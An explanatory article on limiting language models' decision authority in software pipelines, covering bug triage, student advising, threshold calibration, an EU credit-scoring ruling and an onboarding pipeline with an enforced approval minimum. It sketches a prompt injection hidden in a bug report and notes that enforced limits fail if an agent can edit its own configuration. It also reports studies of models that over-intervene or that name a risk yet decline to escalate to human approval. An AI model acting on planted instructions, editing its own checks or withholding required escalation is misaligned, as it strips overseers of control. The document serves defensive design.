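# Limiting the decision authority of language models in software pipelines

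## Labels, rankings, proposals and decisions

A language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces new text in response to an input. Many organisations now run one inside a software pipeline, a chain of steps in which each step works on the previous step's output. For example, a model sorts an incoming message, a script files it, and a clerk answers it. Decision authority is the power to make a decision that takes effect without another component or person having to agree. Limiting the model's decision authority means building the pipeline so that the model describes, sorts or suggests, while another component or a person decides what happens.

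A person, a program that analyses other programs, or a few lines of ordinary code may decide whether to act on a model's proposal. Such arrangements are common, at least in research. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of models that help to run computing services, from data centres out to devices near the user. Most of the designs were hybrids in which the model interpreted requests, generated candidates or planned repairs, while other components checked feasibility and controlled execution.

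A model in a software pipeline produces either estimates or proposals. An estimate describes a case, for example with a label, a score or a place in a ranking, and by itself changes nothing. A proposal is a concrete action, change or plan that something else must accept before it takes effect. In a running system, an estimate can become a decision without anyone intending it, as can happen in the handling of a single bug report.

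### One bug report

Suppose a user reports that a spreadsheet program crashed while saving to a full disk and lost an afternoon's work. *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes manual triage, in which a maintainer verifies the report, looks for duplicates, sets the severity and assigns a developer. Poor triage can delay fixes. In the Eclipse JDT project, which makes tools for Java programmers, some bugs were reassigned more than a dozen times and took up to 100 days to resolve.

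In this hypothetical pipeline, a model labels the report's severity, ranks the report among the open ones and proposes closing it, but code or a person does the closing.

Severity labels differ between projects; *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, gives Blocker, Critical and Minor as typical grades. *TianoForge* (2026), a triage system for the open-source firmware project TianoCore, predicts a priority of low, medium or high. It outputs the level p with the highest probability P(p | b) given the bug report b. A "high" with probability 0.36, against 0.34 and 0.30 for the other levels, therefore looks the same as a "high" with probability 0.98. Any later step meant to treat doubtful labels with more care needs the probabilities too.

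A model holds decision authority whenever the code that reads its output acts on it without applying any condition of its own. If the model labels the spreadsheet report "critical", a field on the report changes, and a developer who disagrees can ignore it. If the project then adds a line of code that phones the on-call engineer, at any hour, whenever that field reads "critical", the same label can wake someone without any further check. So we have to look at the code that reads the output to know who decides.

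The model next ranks the report 140th of 200. This doesn't reject the report, but if the team fixes twenty reports a week while thirty new ones arrive, they may never get to it. If the project also runs a script that closes any report after 60 days without activity, the script will close this one two months later because of its low rank. The ranking will then have taken effect directly, though slowly, and the log will show the script closing the report. Requiring a person to review every report before it expires would stop the ranking from closing reports on its own.

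Then the model finds an older report, about a crash while saving to a network drive, and proposes closing the new one as a duplicate. *TianoForge* counts two bugs as duplicates only if they share a root cause in the same component. A similar topic is not enough, and when in doubt the model should answer "not a duplicate". This default favors the less harmful mistake, since a missed duplicate gives a developer some extra reading, while a false one hides a bug. The full disk and the network drive are separate faults, so the proposal is wrong.

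While the error is only a proposal, a maintainer needs about a minute to read both reports, spot the difference and decline it. A project could also use a gate, a point that a case passes only if stated conditions hold. Here the conditions could be that the older report is still open, both reports name the same component, and neither mentions lost data. The last condition would stop this closure. If the proposal took effect directly, the pipeline would close the report within seconds, a developer would fix the network-drive bug, and people would keep losing work to full disks until somebody complained again.

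The triage agent in GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) runs when a user opens or reopens an issue (the site's word for a report). It has read-only permission on issues. It may request a comment and labels from a list of seven, including "bug", "question" and "documentation", but it cannot request that an issue be closed. No maintainer has to approve a label, so the agent has decision authority over labels. GitHub's *Example* page on automated repository maintenance sets similar limits based on whether the input is trusted. Triage workflows may classify text from first-time contributors without acting on it, while workflows that close issues or apply patches should act only on trusted input.

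### Selecting, authorising, executing, recovering

Closing the report involves several powers, which a pipeline can give to different components. Wu and colleagues distinguish between selecting an action, authorising it, executing it, and recovering afterwards. In the example, selecting means choosing "close as a duplicate of the network-drive report" over the alternatives. Authorising means permitting that closure. Executing means sending the command with an account that has permission to change the tracker. Recovering means finding out that the closure was a mistake and reopening the report.

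The survey distinguishes these powers from the model's role. A model has a "decision-enabling" role when it supplies evidence, objectives or a set of candidates from which something else chooses. It has a "decision-direct" role when it specifies the action or plan itself. A model can write a complete repair plan, including every command, without holding any of the four powers, and a small model with a narrow job can hold all of them for that job. Wu and colleagues conclude that neither the number of agents in a system nor the depth of their planning indicates how much authority the agents have.

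The systems in the survey differ in how much they let the model decide. In LLMSched, which assigns work to machines in a cluster, the model generates candidate schedules and a conventional optimiser refines them under resource constraints. In ARM, a repair system for cloud and edge services, the model selects and invokes actions itself through an interface that exposes only certain operations, and the operator can require human approval for individual actions. Coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands in a loop, have permission modes that work similarly. TAR, a system for responding to security threats, automates the milder responses and sends serious cases to experts. Sending a case to a stricter check in this way is called escalation.

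Recovery is the easiest power to leave out of a design, because a command that runs without an error looks like a success. The survey cites AIM, a system whose model writes repair procedures for failing services. The procedures had a task-completion rate of 71.9% but a successful repair rate of 25%. A pipeline that checked only task completion would report many services as healthy when they were still faulty.

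Checks also differ in force. Wu and colleagues ask whether each check can prevent, redirect or reverse the action, and whether it is independent of the model. A second opinion from the same or another model may improve consistency, but they do not consider it equal to a validator in code, a solver or a human reviewer. An action that passes a check may also still need permission, as when a well-formed closure request requires somebody's consent.

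The survey's reports from live operation mostly concern diagnosis and decision support, while the systems that act on infrastructure ran mainly in controlled test environments. The survey is good evidence that engineers can divide the four powers in many ways, but much weaker evidence of how well each division works over years of use.

### Who may change the decider

Each of the four powers applies to a single case. Somebody also chose the model, wrote its prompt and set the similarity score above which a script closes duplicates, and can change any of these later. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes "occupancy" (who or what makes a given decision) from "revision authority" (who may change the thing that makes it).

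Tan sorts decisions into levels, each of which fixes the options for the level below. In the bug tracker, the lowest level is whether to close this particular report. The next level is the policy, such as a similarity threshold of 0.9. The third is the implementation, which is the code that computes similarity and applies the threshold. The fourth is the design, which determines whether the tracker has an automatic closing step at all. The highest is the purpose, which covers what the tracker is for and what counts as a correct closure. Decisions at the lowest level are frequent and a mistake in one does little harm, but decisions become rarer and more consequential at higher levels.

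A component can have either kind of authority without the other. A model might close thousands of reports a week while only people can change its prompt and threshold. Tan writes of this sort of arrangement, "Occupancy without revision authority is not autonomy; it is an expensive resident." A coding agent might never close a report but have permission to edit the closing script, which lets it change how every future report is handled. An audit that only checked which component closed each report would miss the agent's authority.

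Tan grades systems by the highest level that an AI can revise without a person. A self-tuning system adjusts parameters such as a threshold. It typically fails when the rule itself no longer fits, because no threshold setting helps and nothing in the system signals the problem. A self-rewriting system replaces the code behind a fixed interface, and a self-architecting system, which Tan regards as an aspiration, changes the design. Each grade has a weak form, in which a person or a schedule starts the revision, and a strong form, in which the system also determines when a revision is due.

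Tan argues for delegating more revision authority under three conditions. Every revision must pass a verification procedure, the system must keep a verified fallback that contains no AI, and people must own the purpose, the objective and the rules that no revision may break. Tan argues that with the fallback in place, the system's worst case is the fallback's worst case, provided that the switch back is quick and reversible and the new version has not corrupted any data. The argument depends heavily on those provisos. If a tracker has spent a month closing the wrong reports, returning to last month's script doesn't reopen them. Tan also concedes a deeper difficulty at the top grade, where an AI can redesign the system. A redesign can change what the verification procedure has to check, so somebody then has to check the procedure itself. The argument is conceptual, with worked classifications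 but no experiment.

### Older roots

These ideas predate language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. Giving a triage agent read-only access applies this principle directly. The paper's glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and "thus the unit of accountability". It also defines a "prescript", a rule that a user must follow before getting access, which is meant to make room for human judgement. The glossary distinguishes ways of controlling who may change an authorisation, which is an early form of the question about revision authority.

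Separation of duty came into computer security from bookkeeping. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) gave the example of a purchase in which one person authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, and another authorises the payment, so that fraud requires several people to conspire. Rules that stop programmers from approving their own changes to shared code apply the same idea. Clark and Wilson added that whoever certifies a program as fit to handle protected data must not have the right to run it, which separates revising from deciding. They also required that a program that takes in unchecked data must, for every possible value, either turn it into a valid change or reject it, a rule that fits model output well.

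*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which draws on studies of pilots and air traffic controllers, divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the middle of the scale for decisions, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves (level 5), gives the human a limited time to veto it (level 6), or acts first and informs the human afterwards (level 7). A tracker that closes duplicates unless the reporter objects within a week is at level 6 for decisions, whatever its level for analysis. The four stages resemble the four powers in the survey by Wu and colleagues, but the model has no separate stage for recovery, and it treats approval as a level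 of the decision stage rather than as a separate power.

### Deterministic code and enforced limits

Pipelines of this kind often hand the decision to a deterministic component, code that gives the same output for the same input. Its decisions are repeatable but not necessarily correct. For example, a script might strip version numbers from report titles and close any report whose title then matches an older one. "Crash on export in 3.1" and "Crash on export in 4.0" become identical, so the script closes the second report even if the crash has a new cause. A developer can reproduce the error, find the line responsible and fix it for all future cases, but until then the error affects every matching report. A correct script can also consistently produce wrong results when given wrong labels.

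Model outputs also vary in ways that are harder to identify precisely, as the survey's own screening shows. Wu and colleagues screened 1,200 publication records by running two separately prompted assessments with one model, using the same criteria and the least random setting. The two runs disagreed about 85 records, or 7.1%, though some of the disagreement may come from differences in prompting rather than from chance. A fixed rule then passed a record only if both runs rated it potentially eligible with a confidence of at least 0.8, with supporting text and no unresolved doubt about the publication type. That left 421 records for people to read in full. The final set contained 39 studies, including some found through citations, so the readers rejected roughly nine in ten of the records that had passed.

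People made the final decision on every inclusion in that pipeline, but the model came close to deciding the exclusions. Its assessments and the fixed rule removed the other 779 records without anyone reading them at that stage, though the later citation search could have brought some back.

Repeatability also separates a limit in code from an instruction in a prompt. The instruction "Never close an issue" makes a closure less likely, but the model processes it together with all its other input, including whatever the reporter wrote. If the agent's account has no permission to close issues, a request to close one fails regardless of how the model came to produce it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* builds on this. The agent runs read-only and writes its requests in a structured form, and a separate job with its own permissions carries them out, within set limits for each operation. A rule outside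 the prompt that states what the pipeline allows or requires is called a policy.

If the spreadsheet report ended with a line telling any AI reader to close all reports about data loss, an agent with full permissions might comply, even with a strictly worded prompt. GitHub's triage agent could not, because its permitted requests do not include closing reports. It could still attach a wrong label from its list or post a misleading comment. An enforced limit restricts the damage a model can do but does not change its judgement within that limit. The limit also works only if it is configured correctly and the agent cannot edit the configuration file.

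### What limits buy and what they cost

The authority of models should be limited partly because they make errors, their outputs vary, and outsiders can manipulate them through the text they read. Accountability would be a reason even if models made no more mistakes than people. Somebody has to answer for a wrong closure, and the log records which account made it. Giving an agent its own restricted account keeps that record usable, because an agent that works through a maintainer's account leaves the maintainer's name on closures the maintainer never saw.

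These limits also make a model less useful. *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* notes that the number of reports has outgrown manual triage, which is why projects turn to models. If a person must review every output, the original problem returns. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a model proposes 1,000 closures a month and 3% are wrong. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each proposal works for about 33 hours and can prevent at most 30 bad closures, which is more than an hour of work for each one. That time is well spent if the report is about lost data, but not if it is about a misspelt menu item.

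The reviewer will not catch all 30, either. Tan draws a comparison with driving automation, where partial automation is the most dangerous arrangement because people trust the machine even though it can't handle its own failures, and the human monitor becomes less vigilant as the machine improves. A maintainer who has approved 300 correct closures in a row is poorly placed to notice the next wrong one. Splitting by risk, as TAR does, directs the reviewer's attention to where a mistake would do the most harm. But something has to rate the risk, and if a model does it, a wrong "low" rating takes effect without human review.

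## From a model's estimate to a decision in student advising

Universities have to rate risk in this way when they decide which students to contact during a course. A call from a tutor may help a student who is falling behind, but each call takes an adviser's time and most students don't need one. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, tested whether language models can identify which students need a call. The study used public records of 800 Open University students at 14, 28, 56 and 112 days into a course. For each student and date, a system received only the data available by then and chose a tutor call, a reminder, extra study material, a lighter course load or no action.

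Atkinson scored these choices against a fixed rule, which prescribes a tutor call for assessment scores below 40, or below 50 if the student submits work more than 14 days late. It prescribes study material for scores from 40 up to 65 if the student has fewer than 200 clicks on the course site, a reminder for work more than seven days late, and a lighter load for students with more than one previous attempt and over 400 credits. Otherwise it prescribes no action. It also prescribes no action, even if one of the conditions above applies, when the score is at least 60, work is at most three days late and the student eventually passed. Atkinson calls the rule a "hindsight-optimal" policy because no adviser could know the final result during the course.

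Hindsight affects the standard less than its name suggests. When a student meets the priority condition, the rest of the rule would also prescribe no action, unless the student has a score just above 60 and few clicks, or is a repeat student with a heavy load. The standard therefore consists mostly of cut-offs on data available to every system. Atkinson chose the cut-offs, and the study did not compare them with advisers' judgement or check whether the prescribed actions helped anyone.

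### How often the models recommended action

The study compared six set-ups, or "arms". In three, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the action without training or examples for the task. In the other three, a small model chose the action after being trained on the policy's answers.

| Arm | What chose the action | Intervention rate at day 56, compared with the policy's |
|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-4o, searching text summaries of the records | +28.2 points |
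| B | GPT-4o, querying a database and searching text | +30.6 points |
| C | GPT-4o, reading 12 key figures for each student | +43.6 points |
| D | Small trained network; GPT-4o wrote the explanation | +1.7 points |
| E | Same network; a locally run language model wrote the explanation | +1.7 points |
| F | Decision trees trained on the same labels | about 0 |

At day 56 the policy left 70.1% of students alone, while GPT-4o in arm C recommended action for about 73% (73.5% before rounding). Atkinson calls the difference from the policy's 29.9% a false-positive rate of 43 points, but that term usually means the share of students needing nothing for whom the system recommends action anyway. Even if GPT-4o found every student who needed help, 43.6 of every 100 students received a needless recommendation, so the usual false-positive rate was at least 62% (43.6 of the 70.1 who needed nothing). A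 university with 10,000 students would make at least 4,360 needless contacts in each round of advising.

The paper's main table also reports that GPT-4o matched the policy for 89.8% of students at day 56, but it made too many needless recommendations for that to be possible. Elsewhere the paper gives 51.9%, which is consistent with those recommendations. If 51.9% is correct, GPT-4o did worse than a program that always answers "no action", which would match the policy 70.1% of the time. At day 28, GPT-4o chose the right action for only 58.1% of students, according to the same set of figures as the 51.9%. An office that monitored only the number of interventions would have missed this, because GPT-4o recommended action almost exactly as often as the policy did.

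Atkinson also had a language model grade the recommendations. A fluent argument for a call reads much the same whether or not the call is needed, and the model graded arm B higher than arm A (0.818 against 0.743) even though arm B matched the policy less often.

Newer models might do better than GPT-4o, but the closest evidence, from tutoring, is not encouraging. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two open models tutored a smaller "student" model as it worked on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Each tutor read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once. The tutors interrupted in 90% of the episodes. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone, though Gemini 3 Flash did so less often. Telling the tutors to intervene only if truly necessary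 made little difference.

When Teo and colleagues showed the tutors the complete reasoning and whether the answer was correct, the rate fell to 54% overall and to under 3% where the student had succeeded. So the models could hold back when they were given the outcome, and much of the excess came from acting under uncertainty. An adviser at day 56 is just as uncertain. But a hint in a maths exercise takes far less effort than a phone call, so a newer model might still behave differently in advising.

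### Training a policy to make the choice

In arms D and E, the language model explains a decision made by a far smaller network. The network has about 624,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It reads 12 figures for each student, including score, clicks and submission delay, and a target for how well the student should do. It rates each of the five actions, and code picks the one rated highest. Atkinson trained the network on past students' records, using the policy's action for each week as the label. A decision takes under 5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about 2.3 seconds for GPT-4o in arm C.

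The first version matched the policy in 8.6% of cases at day 14 because the export step had saved an untrained copy of the network. The corrected network matched the policy in 99.8%, 88.0%, 95.6% and 95.4% of cases at the four dates, and in 93.6% of 8,823 decisions overall. Atkinson scored it on different students from the 800 used for GPT-4o, so the two results are not directly comparable. The decision trees in arm F were scored on the same 800 students as GPT-4o and matched the policy in 99.8%, 98.5%, 93.6% and 89.9% of cases.

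These scores are high partly because the task is easy. As Atkinson acknowledges, the trained models mostly learned a simple rule from closely related data, and a university that already had such a rule could run most of it as ordinary code. The average also does not show the worst errors. The network found only 55% of the cases in which the policy prescribed a tutor call, the action meant for the students with the lowest scores.

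A follow-up test in Atkinson's paper gives some reason to doubt its claim that prompting cannot fix the excess recommendations. A revised prompt for arm A stated that most students need no help, gave criteria for each action and included at least two examples of no action. Agreement at day 56 rose from 67.2% to 87.8%, and the model now recommended action too rarely, by 5.6 points. Atkinson wrote the prompt after seeing the errors it had to correct, and some of the follow-up's day-14 figures conflict with the main results. Even so, the claim that only training works looks too strong. Atkinson is the founder and chief executive of Verificate, which develops the trained system.

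A decision can match a rule without helping the student. In *DICE*, Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026) trained a maths tutor on a more direct measure. They valued each action by simulating how the student would continue after it and after no intervention, then taking the difference in progress. By this measure, nearly half of the interventions in the tutoring data they examined had no benefit or did harm. Their tutor first picks one of six actions and then writes guidance, unless the action is to accept the student's answer and move on. In simulated sessions, it almost never intervened needlessly, and students reached correct solutions in three to four fewer turns than with existing tutors. The method has yet to show the same benefit for real students.

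### Separating the signal from the rule

*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) describes a general design in which each decision has a list of possible actions, a context that holds the relevant information, and a function that maps the context to an action. A language model may supply signals for the context, such as the probability that a student will fail. The function is deterministic code, separate from the model. It can include fixed limits, such as a minimum level of approval that applies regardless of the model's label.

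Sun tested the design in three experiments, all with small models. In the first, a model had to schedule a meeting from a request that lacked up to four details, and could either ask a question or create the event. When the model made this choice in response to a single prompt, its success rate fell from 100% with at most one detail missing to 10% with all four missing. When the model only judged whether the details were complete, and code triggered a question if they were not, the system succeeded every time.

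In the second experiment, the system searched for one person among 200 from a partial description. It could ask for another attribute, inspect a candidate, or reject a candidate and try another. Code that tracked the remaining candidates always succeeded. With the same policy written into the prompt instead, the model succeeded 95% and 100% of the time in two scenarios where the number of candidates was visible. It succeeded only 35% of the time in the hardest scenario, where it did not receive the updated list of candidates. That result shows the value of keeping track of the facts, but it is only weak evidence that code follows a policy better than a model does.

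In the third, a model had to decide whether the passages it had retrieved were enough to answer a question or whether to fetch more. Sun's table covers 50 questions for which further retrieval would find the answer. A single prompt succeeded on 14% of them, while a separate estimate with a fixed threshold succeeded on 88% (the paper's text gives 12% and 86%). In 64% of the single prompt's failures, the model wrote that the answer was missing but still stopped. Because the threshold was separate, Sun could also change the signal without changing the rule, and combining the model's estimate with a measure of text similarity raised success to 94%.

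Separating the estimate from the decision also makes failures easier to trace. Suppose a student fails the course without ever getting a call. If the log shows an estimated risk of 5%, the estimate may have been wrong. If it shows 30% and the rule required 50% for a call, the rule prevented the call. If it shows 70% and the rule triggered a call, the fault lies in carrying out the call, perhaps because the phone number was outdated.

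Sun found an execution failure of this kind in the scheduling experiment. With a different model, Llama 3, the success rate was only 75% when one detail was missing. In the main failures, the estimator correctly identified the meeting's duration as missing and the rule correctly called for a question, but the component that wrote the question produced one about something the user had already provided. Sun restricted that component to the missing details, and the success rate rose to 100% with no change to the estimator or the rule.

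### Choosing a threshold

If the signal is a probability, an institution can derive the rule from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a student needs help, N the cost of a needless call, and M the cost of missing a student who needs one. A call is needless with probability 1 − p, so calling has an expected cost of (1 − p)N. Not calling has an expected cost of pM. Calling is the cheaper choice when

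(1 − p)N < pM, which rearranges to p > N / (N + M).

If a needless call has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 4, the threshold for calling is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. For a student with a 0.3 probability of needing a call, the expected loss is 0.7 from calling and 1.2 from not calling. At a probability of 0.1, it is 0.9 from calling and 0.4 from not calling. A threshold of 0.5 would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad.

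This assumes that a call always solves the problem. If it works half the time, it prevents only half the cost of a miss, and the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.33. A call that never works is not worth making at any probability, so the decision should depend on the benefit of acting, which Pal and colleagues measure, as well as on the student's need.

Whether GPT-4o really recommended contact too often also depends on how bad a needless call is compared with a missed student. It had no examples showing how the institution weighed the two. If a miss were 19 times as bad as a needless call, the threshold would be 0.05, and contacting most students might be sensible. Atkinson's policy implies some other weighting but doesn't state it. In the trained network, the trade-off is implicit in the labels and in the extra weight that Atkinson gave to rare actions during training. If the university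 instead states the harm of each error as a number, advisers can dispute the trade-off more easily, and the university can change it without retraining anything.

### Why scores need calibration

A threshold of 0.2 makes sense only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the students with a score of 0.2 need help. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.1 to 100 students, of whom 30 need help. None of them reaches the threshold, so none gets a call, and the total loss is 30 × 4 = 120. Calling all 100 would have reduced the loss to 70. This can happen even if the model ranks the students correctly.

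In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) measured calibration in models that software uses as automated decision gates. They compared ordinary classifiers and language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted option without writing any text. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers by confidence into ten equal groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Jev, a commercial decision model, had an error of about 0.03 both on workflow decisions and on sorting requests by intent. Its error was 0.25 on social-science tasks, such as predicting whether an online conversation would turn hostile.

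The number of options can also worsen calibration. Some models divide their raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly but leaves the order of the options unchanged. Kev-9B, an open decision model, comes with a temperature of 2.30, which its developer fitted on questions with few options. On a task with 150 options, this setting raised the calibration error from 0.051 to 0.377. Accuracy stayed at 85%, so testing accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

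A threshold set for one model may therefore fail for another. With one method of reading probabilities from the language model Gemma-4-31B, the model's first choice had a probability of at least 0.999 in 96% of the intent decisions. A threshold of 0.9 would accept almost all of those answers, including the wrong ones. The same threshold would reject many of Kev-9B's correct answers because that model's probabilities are flattened. The names of the options can also affect a model's answers. When Rafe and Das swapped the names "yes" and "no" but kept the descriptions in place, about half of Jev's answers to yes-or-no workflow questions flipped.

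Rafe and Das recommend refitting the temperature for each task, choosing the threshold on labelled cases from that task, and checking the error rate on further cases. With thresholds chosen on separate data to target a 5% error rate, Jev could answer 93% of the intent requests but only 17% of the workflow questions. Its error rate on the workflow questions was still 5.8%. A threshold chosen for familiar cases also gives limited protection against unfamiliar ones. In the intent task, Jev's gate accepted 31% of the requests that fitted none of the 150 options. Adding an explicit "out of scope" option reduced this to 19.5%.

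### Sending doubtful cases to a second model

A gate can escalate cases to a second model when the first model's confidence is too low. The idea is older than language models; Rafe and Das cite a 1970 rule by Chow that balances errors against abstentions. They give the accuracy of the two models combined as A + eD, where A is the first model's accuracy on all cases, e is the share of cases it escalates, and D is the second model's accuracy minus the first model's on the escalated cases.

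Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and escalates a quarter of its cases to a second model. On those cases, the first model would have been right 50% of the time, and the second is right 70% of the time. The difference, D, is 20 points, so escalation raises overall accuracy by 0.25 × 20 = 5 points, to 85%. If the second model were also right only 50% of the time on those cases, D would be zero and escalation would add cost without improving accuracy, however well the second model did on other cases.

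Rafe and Das found both efficient and wasteful pairings on the intent task. The small model this-that-model-1.0, adapted from one trained on that task, was 86.3% accurate alone. It reached 92.7% by escalating 25% of its cases to Jev, which implies a D of about 25 points. The pair was roughly as accurate as Jev alone and cost 43% as much. Kev-9B improved from 85.0% to 91.0% by escalating 56% of its cases to Jev, which implies a D of only about 11 points, and this pair cost 8% more than Jev alone.

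The same test applies when the second stage is a person. An adviser may correct many doubtful cases if they know the student, but may add little if they see only the same 12 figures. But the formula counts all errors equally, so an advising office would need to replace accuracy with a measure that weights needless calls and misses by how serious each is.

### Rankings with a cut-off

Many offices have no explicit threshold, so staff work down a ranked list until they run out of time. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 alerts about students, 20 of them real, and staff read the first 100. If those include 17 of the real alerts, the other three students get no help. As with the low-ranked bug report, nobody decided to drop them. The ranking and the staff's working hours determined which 900 alerts went unread. A risk label on a code change has the same effect if reviewers open only the changes marked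 "high".

The cut-off also changes with the workload. If 2,000 alerts arrive the following week, the same staff will read the top 5% instead of the top 10%, and may no longer read the alert for a student whose score has not changed.

Stopping at 100 could still be the right choice. The other 900 alerts include three real ones and 897 false ones, so reading them all is worthwhile only if missing a student is more than 299 times as bad as reading a false alert. Somebody should make that comparison, but the office can't do so without knowing roughly how many real alerts it misses. Staff who read only the first 100 would find 17 real alerts and not know about the other three. They could check a random sample of the unread alerts, but at 20 a week they would find a real one only about every 15 weeks.

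### When a score counts as a decision

EU law can treat a score as a decision even when another organisation acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) established this in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

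Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had calculated the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not have the information.

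The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under that article now fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, legislation authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the result.

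The ruling concerns credit and does not settle whether a missed tutor call affects a student significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. If the effect is significant enough, a company that sells risk scores to universities could not avoid the article merely because advisers make the calls. A court would have to examine how strongly the advisers draw on the scores. In an office that reads only the first 100 of 1,000 alerts, the score alone determines which 900 students no adviser considers.

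## A minimum level of approval in employee onboarding

Some cases need a person's decision regardless of how a model rates them. For example, a company's policy may require someone to give approval before a new supervisor gets access to sensitive customer data. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a model proposes a level of approval for each new employee and code enforces a minimum.

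The pipeline onboards new staff at a contact-centre company. For each employee, a model chooses the work mode (remote or on site), the role profile, and the level of approval ("standard", "enhanced" or "human approval required"). Ordinary code then creates the account, the mailbox and any remote access. The model also drafts a welcome email and a brief for the manager, but these texts cannot change the choices.

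### From record to action

Each choice goes through up to four stages. Code first checks that the employee's record has the required fields in the right format. The model then picks one option from a closed list and returns it with a confidence level and a reason. Next, code works out the minimum approval that company policy requires and raises the model's choice to that minimum if it is lower. The fourth stage is a fallback. If the model's output is malformed, names an option outside the list, or lacks a confidence level or a reason, code discards it and applies a fixed rule without asking the model again.

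The closed list stops the model from returning an option that the rest of the pipeline could not carry out, such as "approve for two weeks". The approval options are also ordered from least to most strict, so code can compare any two.

The minimum depends on three fields in the record. Employees with high data access need human approval if they are also managers, executives or contractors. Others with high access, and all other contractors, need at least the enhanced level. Everyone else needs at least the standard level. The company keeps this policy outside the prompt, and the model never receives it.

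Only the approval level has a minimum. The record already states the work mode, so if the model gives a different one, code replaces it with the recorded value. The model can choose any role profile from a closed list.

### Why the action cannot fall below the minimum

For an employee e, let M(e) be the model's choice, P(e) the policy minimum and F(e) the fallback. The action A(e) that the pipeline executes is

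A(e) = max(M(e), P(e)) if the model's output is usable, and

A(e) = F(e) if it is not,

where max means the stricter of the two options.

When the model's output is usable, the pipeline takes the stricter of the model's choice and the minimum, max(M(e), P(e)), so the action cannot fall below P(e). For unusable output, the design requires a fallback at least as strict as the minimum, F(e) ≥ P(e). The pipeline meets this requirement because it computes both from the same fields and policy. A(e) ≥ P(e) therefore holds for every record that passes the first check. If the minimum is human approval, the action must also be human approval, because the list contains nothing stricter.

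For example, a supervisor joins as a contractor, works on site and has high data access. The record passes the check, and the model proposes the "enhanced" level. High access and contractor status together require at least human approval, so code raises the proposal by one level and logs the change. It then holds the sensitive set-up tasks until a person signs them off. If the model's reply had been garbled, the fallback would have produced the same result.

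If this contractor had only medium access, the minimum would be "enhanced" and the model's proposal would stand. The model could also have chosen human approval in that case, because it may always go above the minimum.

### The test on 166 profiles

Pacella and colleagues tested the pipeline on 166 synthetic profiles that a contact-centre company built to resemble its own hiring. The policy requires human approval for 43 of these profiles. The researchers ran two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with and without the minimum approval level, and also ran the fixed rules alone. Accuracy in the table is how often the pipeline correctly decided whether a person had to approve.

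| Set-up | Sent to a person, of the 43 who needed it | Sent needlessly, of the other 123 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules alone | 43 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 | 0 | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5 with the minimum | 43 | 0 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 43 | 10 | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 with the minimum | 43 | 8 | 95.2% |

Qwen2.5 alone chose "enhanced" for all 43 employees who needed human approval. For one supervisor, it wrote that the role, seniority and data access made the case risky, but that "enhanced" would add controls without requiring further human approval. Its accuracy was 74.1%, the same as a program that never required approval would score, because 123 of the 166 employees didn't need it.

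Some newer small models also name a danger without escalating it. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five open models simulated medical tasks, such as answering patients' messages. The models missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations, even though they were told in the prompt that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one. When one model received a request to refill a thyroid medicine, it named the symptoms of an overactive thyroid but asked for clarification instead of alerting a clinician. A single author wrote the correct answers, so those answers may not match what clinicians would do.

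The minimum also made the onboarding results more consistent. Qwen2.5 alone gave 73% of the 166 employees the same approval level in all three runs. With the minimum, all 166 got the same level each time. Qwen2.5 never assigned human approval, so its answers must have varied between "standard" and "enhanced". Where the minimum is "enhanced", code turns both answers into "enhanced". The model itself did not become more consistent, and a model that varied above the minimum would still produce varying results.

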